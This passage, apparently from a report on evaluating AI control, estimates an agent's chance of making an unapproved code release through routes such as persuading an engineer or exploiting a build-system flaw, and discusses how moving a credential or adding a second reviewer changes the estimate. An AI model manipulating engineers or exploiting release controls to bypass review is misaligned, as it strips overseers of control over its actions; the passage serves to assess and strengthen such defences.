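| Persuade an engineer | 1–22% | 1–36% |
| Exploit a flaw in the build system | 0–26% | 0–41% |

The agent's overall chance is at least as high as its chance on its best route, so the lower end is 36 per cent. For the upper end, the company assumes that the routes are independent and that the agent can try all three:

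1 − (0.10 × 0.64 × 0.59) = 0.96

This is deliberately generous, because a failure on one route might alert the engineers before the agent could try another. The range is 36 to 96 per cent, so the company concludes that the agent could make an unapproved release. This conclusion depends on the copy being accurate. If the real build system has a check on the credential that the copy lacks, the chance of success could be below 36 per cent.

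Suppose the company moves the credential to a separate system that releases code only when an engineer signs in. If this completely closes the first route and doesn't affect the others, the range becomes 1 to 62 per cent, which supports neither conclusion. The agent's skills haven't changed, but the company has removed the route that gave the clearest evidence of its ability.

More testing might rule out the build-system route, but it would take about 600 failures in a row to bring the upper end down to 1 per cent with the margin included. More testing probably wouldn't rule out persuasion, because the engineers have already approved two of the marked changes. To reach "could not", the company would have to improve its review process, perhaps by requiring a second reviewer, and then test the agent again.
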